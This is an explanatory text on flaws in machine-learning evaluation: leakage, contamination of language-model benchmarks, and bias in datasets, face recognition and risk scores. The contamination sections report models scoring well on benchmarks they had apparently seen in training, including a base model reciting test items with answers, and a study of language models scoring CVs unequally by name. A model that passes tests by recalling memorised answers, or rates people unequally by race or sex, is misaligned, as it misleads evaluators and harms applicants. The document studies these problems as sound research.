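Preprocessing errors are easy to miss because developers do keep the test set separate afterwards. For example, developers often fill in missing values with estimates based on the other records. If they do this before splitting the data, the test records affect the training records. If the estimates also draw on the outcome column, a filled-in value in a test record can partly reveal the right answer. A similar error occurs when developers copy rare cases to balance a dataset before splitting it, because copies of the same case then end up in both the training and test sets. In cross-validation, developers have to repeat all these steps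 separately for each of the K fits.

Only someone who knows how the data was produced can spot an input that reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for treating it. The model would perform just as well on any random test set from the same dataset, but it would be of little use for a patient who had not yet been diagnosed.

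Kapoor and Narayanan's survey covered 22 papers that had documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Law accounts for almost a quarter of the affected studies, because one review found problems in 156 of the 171 legal studies it examined. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, calls the total a vast underestimate, since fields that look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. This is plausible, but the list can't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because reviewers may well choose fields and methods they already suspect.

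Kapoor and Narayanan also checked how correcting the errors changes a field's conclusions. They chose civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Of 124 papers, 12 made predictions with a proper test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed the complex models were better. One had filled in missing values for training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

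After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised those of the complex models more. Small test sets also made scores uncertain. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

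Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers explain why their results are free of leakage. The form would have exposed all four errors if the researchers had answered correctly. Reviewers can check the answers only if they have the code and data.

### Detecting contamination in language models

The web isn't divided into training and test data, so the developer of a language model has to find and remove a benchmark's text to avoid contamination (benchmark questions or answers in the training data). Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. In both cases, showing that a model has seen a question doesn't by itself show that this raised its score.

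A developer with access to the training text can search it for runs of words from the benchmark. The result depends heavily on the length of the run. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) concludes that a reasonable length depends on how long the benchmark's texts are.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training text of the open model OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The training text contained 15 consecutive words from the middle of the problem for 53% of the problems that were long enough, and 25 consecutive words for 35%.

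Searching for short runs of text gives false positives because stock phrases match by accident. "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in that training text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) therefore proposes judging each search rule by whether models do better on the items it flags. This check is sensible, but models might also do better on those items because they are easier.

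Text search also gives false negatives, because it misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded benchmark questions in the data used for the later training of the model Olmo 3, and then trained models on such questions. At realistic rates of contamination, this raised scores on other items from the same benchmark about as much as training on exact copies did, or more. Scores on related benchmarks did not improve, so the models had learned something about the benchmark but little about the subject.

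A tester who doesn't have the training text can give the model the first part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. Anand measured how often this test is wrong, using seven models and 60 recent contest problems, most of which the models could not have seen. The models never completed an unseen problem word for word when given 40% or 60% of it, but they did so in 8.6% of cases when given 80%, because contest problems often end with a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n". Anand recommends giving at most 60% of the question and comparing the model with models from other families, which will also guess predictable endings.

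The completion test can miss contamination too. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek trained this model further, and the resulting model completed only 2.6%. It may have lost the exact wording but kept the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand says the experiment doesn't prove this.

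Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, on the theory that these are higher for text it was trained on. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compared several detectors on 11 models, using datasets known to be in or absent from each model's training data. The threshold was set to flag about 5% of the clean datasets by mistake. Three standard probability methods found only 16 to 26 of the 129 contaminated datasets. The paper's own method, which needs only the text that a model generates, found 116. Even with that method, many of the flagged datasets would be clean if contamination were rare. If 10 of 100 benchmarks were contaminated, a detector with these error rates would flag about nine of them, along with four or five clean ones.

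Detecting contamination may also be harder in real audits than in such comparisons. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies distribution shift and scale as two conditions under which detectors fail. One detector it examines reports contamination whenever a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.1, so it can raise false alarms on up to a tenth of clean datasets even if the test's assumptions hold. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

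### Writing the test again

A tester who doesn't know what a model has seen in training can write new questions like those in a benchmark and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 2,108 new problems without help from language models, discarded those that failed checks, and chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. They called this set GSM1k.

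Comparing scores on the old and new problems only works if the new ones are no harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems from GSM8K and 4.36 new ones from GSM1k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of equal difficulty than most rebuilt tests have, although only 14 people took part in the timed test.

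Some models, including most versions of Phi and Mistral, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of newly written arithmetic problems, than on GSM8k, the public benchmark it was modeled on. The leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

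A drop can have causes other than contamination. By chance alone, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points on 1,205 problems. A developer may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of the model that did best on GSM8K. One of the models with the largest drops assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability, which suggests that it was not trained on the problems themselves. Contamination can also occur without a noticeable drop. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in their training text, but those models showed almost no drop. A strong model may have been trained on every question and still be able to solve new ones. The comparison directly measures how far the old score overstates performance on new problems, which is usually what a customer wants to know.

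### Adding test items in known doses

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more exactly by deliberately adding test data to the training text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models, with up to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them.

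The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, which is a very large share. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. However, these results do not show that a few copies are harmless in general, because larger models memorise more readily.

The experiment also shows how a model can train on test problems without its score being inflated. A single copy of the problems was enough to bring the loss on them below the estimated noise floor for almost all the models, even though they solved no more problems. A detector based on probabilities might correctly flag such a model when its score needs no correction.

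Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that training on test answers raised accuracy even when the tasks were reworded. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a label that identified the task. The right answer was arbitrary, so a model could learn it only from training. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, and compared the two copies on the same tasks. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure.

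The two studies probably disagree because their models learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had memorised long solutions word for word, which were useless once the numbers changed. Singh's models had learned a link between a label and an answer, and that link still held after the rewording. The size of Singh's effect depends partly on the experiment's settings, since each answer appeared in two formats, 32 times each. It therefore can't serve as a standard correction for other models, but the result does show that rewording a benchmark won't always remove the benefit of having trained on it.

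### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

For more than a year, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well language models repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the problem was fixed. Hidden tests then check the model's changes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those they considered faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

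OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the report, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

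The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a model without prior knowledge of the tasks fails all 82, it can score at most about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for improvement.

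The second reason is contamination, which the faulty tests helped to reveal. If a model uses a required name that it could not have known from the task, the solution was probably in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

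OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could recite a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. Because GPT-5 was given the solutions and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

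This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered. Some of what the models remembered would also help them outside the test, because knowing a popular project's code and release notes is useful in real programming work. The faulty tests are the stronger reason for retiring the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases, none of them a complete fix.

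A model can also find the answer during the test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project from the test environment, because that history contains the human solution.

### A model that recites its tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports much more extensive contamination in a base model, which is a model that has had the main phase of training but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers gave four Chinese base models some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, in their original order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from a programming problem.

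The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. By this rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8%, while the models from DeepSeek and Tencent leaked 9.1% and 6.7%. None of the leaked text was in the input, so these matches are much harder to explain without leakage than a model's completion of a half-given question. WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. All four models matched 13–14% of it, probably by working out one sentence from the other. A model with a low count may still have seen items in training that it doesn't reproduce.

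The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last when leaked questions earned no credit. But this scoring also penalises a model for leaked questions that it could have answered unaided, and the published figures suggest there were many. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% because 80.1% of the problems had leaked. The remaining score came entirely from the other 19.9% of problems, so the model solved about 86% of those it didn't recite. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the same calculation gives about 97%, compared with a reported score of 98.6%.

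These percentages may be too high as well, since ERNIE could have trained on the remaining items without reciting them. If the researchers found all the leaked items, and if having seen an item never lowers ERNIE's score, its average without contamination is between 68.6 and 85.2. The other three models' averages fall inside that range, so ERNIE might be the best of the four or the worst. Its outputs also don't show whether Baidu added the test files on purpose or picked them up from the web.

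### Private, fresh and altered tests

The most obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep a test private, which OpenAI now recommends. But Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that other researchers can't easily check the results of a private test. The test also isn't fully private, because a tester has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its models. Zhang and colleagues kept some GSM1k problems in reserve in case the rest leaked this way.

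It is less clear whether private tests stay useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and judged 29 saturated, meaning they no longer reliably separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, so the study could have missed even a large difference. Saturation also differs from contamination, because even an uncontaminated test will saturate once several models can complete all its tasks.

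Larger tests were less often saturated partly because of how Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, but calculated the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, so a test with 10,000 items was treated as if it had 100. If the top five models scored about 80% on that test and were within roughly 3.4 points of one another, it would count as saturated, even though the first and fifth would be easy to tell apart with the usual formula. The advice to use larger tests is still sound.

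Al-Lawati and colleagues propose an option between public and private tests. The benchmark's makers would publish each question only as the internal state of a model that has just read it. Another model could continue from that state and answer, but a developer would have no text to train on. The internal state would have to be translated accurately from one model to another, because translation errors would lower the score.

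Testers can also keep writing new questions. This works best if the questions appear after the model's training has ended, but new questions aren't always original. Anand notes that other researchers found that versions of several problems from a 2025 mathematics contest were online before the contest. Continually replacing questions is also expensive and makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

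Changing existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the originals is a likely cause, but the altered tasks might also be harder. People would have to try both versions, as they did for GSM1k, to separate the two explanations.

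### Correcting a contaminated score

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to correct the score instead of replacing the test. Developers would deliberately put a few randomly chosen test items into the training data and record which ones. They could then compare the model's behaviour on items known to be in the training data with its behaviour on items that were not, and estimate which other test items it has memorised.

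Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered item i correctly and 0 if not. Let pᵢ be the estimated probability that it had memorised the item, and qᵢ the probability that it would have answered correctly without having seen it. The corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\big].$$

If the model clearly hasn't memorised an item, this uses its actual answer. If it clearly has, this uses qᵢ, an estimate of how the model would have done without memorising the item. Giving no credit for leaked items means setting qᵢ to zero for all of them, which gives ERNIE a score of 17% on GSM8K. Setting qᵢ to 0.86, ERNIE's accuracy on the problems it didn't recite, would give about 86%.

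Leaving out the leaked items would give the same 86%, but that figure is only right if the leaked items are as hard as the rest. If they are harder, the score on the remaining items will be too high, and the developer needs a separate estimate of qᵢ for each item, for example from how other models do on it.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair were trained identically, except that one was also trained on test items. About 10 inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple estimate of pᵢ, while estimating qᵢ took much more data. The estimates of pᵢ were nearly perfect for items that appeared at least 64 times in the training data, but little better than guessing for items that appeared once. That inaccuracy may matter less if a single copy raises scores as little in large models as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' small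 ones.

Outsiders can't apply this method to a finished model, because someone has to insert the items before training ends. Developers would also have to publish which items they inserted, or let an auditor choose them.

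## Bias against groups and bias in labels

A test set can mislead even if no developer has overused it and no model has trained on it. As with the bank's file of accepted applicants, a random split leaves the same people out of both parts, and it also puts the same kinds of wrong label in both. Let y be the outcome that matters and ỹ the outcome that somebody recorded. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde y)\sim \text{collected}}\,[\ell(f(x),\tilde y)]}_{\text{what held-out error estimates}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{use}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]}_{\text{what the developer wants to know}}$$

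can differ both in whose cases they average over and in which outcome they treat as correct. To find the difference, a tester needs cases from the people missing from the data, or a better record of the outcome.

The speech collection TIMIT is an early example. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), reports that 578 of TIMIT's 630 speakers were white and 26 were Black. On a test set with those proportions, a program that misunderstood every Black speaker would lose only about four percentage points of accuracy.

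### How bias gets into data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "training data bias" is too broad a term to be useful, because different problems need different remedies. They describe an engineer whose smile detector often misses women's smiles because it was trained on too few examples of women. She adds many more photographs of women, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as unsuitable for jobs. He also adds more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human ratings that were unfair to women.

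They distinguish six sources of harm, some of which arise after data collection. The last column of the table applies their argument to each.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately record a world that the model should not reproduce | Image searches for "CEO" when women led 5% of the largest US companies | No |
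| Representation bias | Some people have too few examples | About 1% of ImageNet's photographs come from China and 2% from India | Yes, if the data come from those people |
| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity stands in for the real one, less accurately for some groups | Arrests as a measure of crime | Only with a better measure |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A blood-sugar measure that varies with ethnicity and sex | Only if the model can learn the difference |
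| Evaluation bias | The test cases or the score don't reflect the people served | Face benchmarks with few dark-skinned women | Yes, in the test set |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a task it was not built for | Crime-risk scores used to set the length of a sentence | No |

Representation bias can occur even when the sample is random. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 50 of its members, which may be too few for the model to learn what is particular to that group.

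Bias is especially hard to detect when past decisions are recorded as truth. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified, and interviewers approve every qualified man, four in five of the qualified women, and nobody else. A model that reproduces these decisions perfectly has zero error on held-out data, but it rejects a fifth of the qualified women.

Uneven monitoring can also produce data that seems to justify it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a group of factory workers whom managers watch more closely than others. The managers will find more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on the records may recommend watching the group even more closely.

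### Measuring error group by group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting error separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 300 of them from a group that makes up 3% of the population. The model is wrong on 20% of that group and 5% of everyone else. Its overall error is

$$0.03 \times 20\% + 0.97 \times 5\% = 5.45\%.$$

The average error rate of 5.45% does not show that one group's error rate was four times that of the rest. Eliminating this disparity would lower the average by 0.45 points, about the same as the average's 95% margin of error.

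Choosing models by their average error can therefore make results worse for the small group. If a new version cut the majority's error to 4.5% and raised the small group's to 35%, the overall error would fall slightly, to 5.42%, and a developer who looked only at the average would prefer the new version.

The group's error rate is uncertain because it comes from only 300 cases. By the normal approximation, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300), or about 4.5 points. Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points, but the group's true error could plausibly be 16% or 24%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,540 cases from the group. A random sample would need about 51,000 people to include that many, so it's usually cheaper to recruit extra members of the group and weight the results when computing the overall average.

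The shortage is worse for intersections, such as older women within one ethnic group. Dividing the 300 cases by sex and four age bands leaves about 37 in each subgroup, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at the same error rate. But a tester who skips the intersections may miss a problem that affects only one of them.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester compares 40 groups with the average at the usual 5% significance level, and the model's true error rate is the same for all of them, about two will appear to differ by chance. (If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.) The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. The 15-point gap is still clearly significant after this correction. A group of 300 with an error of 10%, against 5% for the rest, would show a significant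 difference before the correction but not after it, even though the model's true error rate might be twice as high for that group. A sensible compromise is to list the most important groups in advance and retest any surprising result on new cases.

Accuracy by group can mislead too. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that predicts from 1994 census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is about 85% accurate overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everybody in those two groups earned less than $50,000, so a program that always predicted low earnings for them would also score well. For each group, the tester should report how often the model misses high earners and how often it wrongly predicts high earnings.

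### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known disaggregated evaluation is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, so that the photographs would be of similar quality and include many people with dark skin. They labelled each portrait by sex and skin type.

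In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the systems on the same portraits, along with systems from two more companies.

| Company | Overall error, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
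| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The portraits included 271 women with darker skin, enough for a margin of error under six percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gaps. Reporting results only by sex or only by skin type would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product was wrong on 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

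Existing benchmarks had hidden these errors. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. At a 4.4% share, a 34.7% error rate on dark-skinned women adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The follow-up suggests that public criticism worked, since the three companies named in 2018 improved a great deal and the two newcomers had errors like those in the first audit. But the companies weren't chosen at random. The follow-up reused the original portraits, so some of the improvement could be adaptation to that benchmark. Both audits tested systems on guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying the person.

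### Recognising faces

A face recognition system compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a match. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

False non-matches and false matches differ between groups for different reasons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on the photograph, and a camera that underexposes dark skin or isn't adjusted for short people will produce more of them. False matches vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Better lighting at an airport could therefore reduce the disparity in false non-matches with almost no effect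 on the disparity in false matches.

False matches also multiply when a system searches a large database. If each comparison has a false-match rate of FMR and the database holds N people, the chance that a search for somebody who isn't in it returns a wrong person is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

when the result is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 cheats and a false-match rate of one in a million. With 10,000 visitors a day, it should expect five false matches daily. If one group's rate is ten times higher, its members will face about ten times as many false matches per visit. (Some search algorithms keep the rate roughly constant as the database grows, so testers have to measure them directly.)

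Grother reports that false-match rates still vary by group for most of the algorithms companies have submitted to NIST since 2019. In one example, the threshold was set so that about 1 in 500 searches for East European women returned a wrong person. At that threshold, the rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which is consistent with training data being an important cause of the differences but doesn't prove it.

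### The UK police tests

The UK government published a test of its own facial recognition system in December 2025. British police compare about 25,000 photographs of unknown people a month with roughly 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the system's algorithm, made by Cognitec, with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. To measure false matches, it removed each volunteer's own photograph from the database before searching.

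| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

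The threshold determines which disparity appears. At 0.90 the system made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. At 0.80 it found nearly everyone, and its false matches mainly involved Black women and Asian people of both sexes.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at some settings Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women. The figure is correct for the 0.80 setting, but the 0.1% false match rate for white women comes from about one false match in roughly 800 searches, so the true ratio could be very different. The ratio is about 12 at 0.75, where there are more false matches to count, and about 5 at 0.70. The evidence for a large difference is much stronger than the evidence for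 any particular ratio.

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and each supplied about ten photographs. If the searches using those photographs were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% would be about 1.2 points. The laboratory gives a higher figure, 2.6 points, because a woman who resembles somebody in the database tends to do so in all her photographs. It also ran a dozen main comparisons without correcting for their number. After a strict correction, the differences by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men would still be statistically significant, but the overall difference in false matches between the sexes would not.

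Each group's share of the errors also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, as if the demographic mix of searches matched that of arrests. Black women account for 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top match. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the people wrongly returned. More white men than Black women would therefore be wrongly returned, although each search for a Black woman is far more likely to go wrong.

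Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The results therefore describe the software the police were using, not the best software available.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Separate error rates for each group won't reveal bias if the label is biased. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan showed this in 2019 with a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find patients with serious health needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, because costs are easy to obtain from insurance records.

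The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs well for both groups. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed little wrong, even if the results were separated by race.

The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally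 sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. The number of diagnosed illnesses is an imperfect measure of health, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. This probably makes the disparity look too small, and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker.

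When a task has no trustworthy labels, a tester can change one detail of the input and see whether the output changes. In 2025, Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai used this method to test five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had the models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random to suggest the applicant's race and sex. Among equally qualified applicants, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

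Because the names were assigned at random, the researchers didn't need to know who would have been good at the job. The results also show why race and gender should be examined together, since an average over all Black applicants would have combined a penalty for men with an advantage for women. But the experiment measures only the effect of a name. Even if names had no effect on a model's scores, the model could still give too little weight to experience that is more common in one group. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the direction and size of the effect may have changed.

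### The dispute over COMPAS

Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict even when people agree on the labels and there are plenty of test cases. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against whether police charged them with a new offence within two years.

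| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, by this measure | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants, since about 60% of those who received it in each group reoffended. The figures support both claims.

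Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two standards conflict. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of those labelled higher risk who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk. Correct higher-risk labels make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken labels by the share who don't reoffend gives

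$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ, unless nobody is wrongly labelled or every reoffender is missed. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, the Broward County figures for p give an FPR of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

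Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores between 0 and 1. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every score. The average score in a group then equals p. Write a for the average score of those who reoffend and b for that of those who don't. It follows that

$$pa + (1-p)b = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-a).$$

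Two groups with different values of p can share the same a and b only if prediction is perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0. Otherwise, a calibrated score must give reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both a higher average in one group than in the other. More data or better engineering can't prevent this while the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

Nobody can tell from the proofs which measure to give up. Calibration matters to a judge, who needs a score to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The false-positive rate matters to people who will not reoffend and could be jailed because of a mistaken label. Making that rate equal would generally require different cut-offs for different groups, so one person might be released and another with the same estimated risk jailed. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that this is a poor remedy, because error rates depend on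 how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the program treats people. They also point out that calibration is not enough, because a lender could ignore individual records, give everybody in a neighbourhood the same average score, and still be calibrated while turning down reliable borrowers in poor areas.

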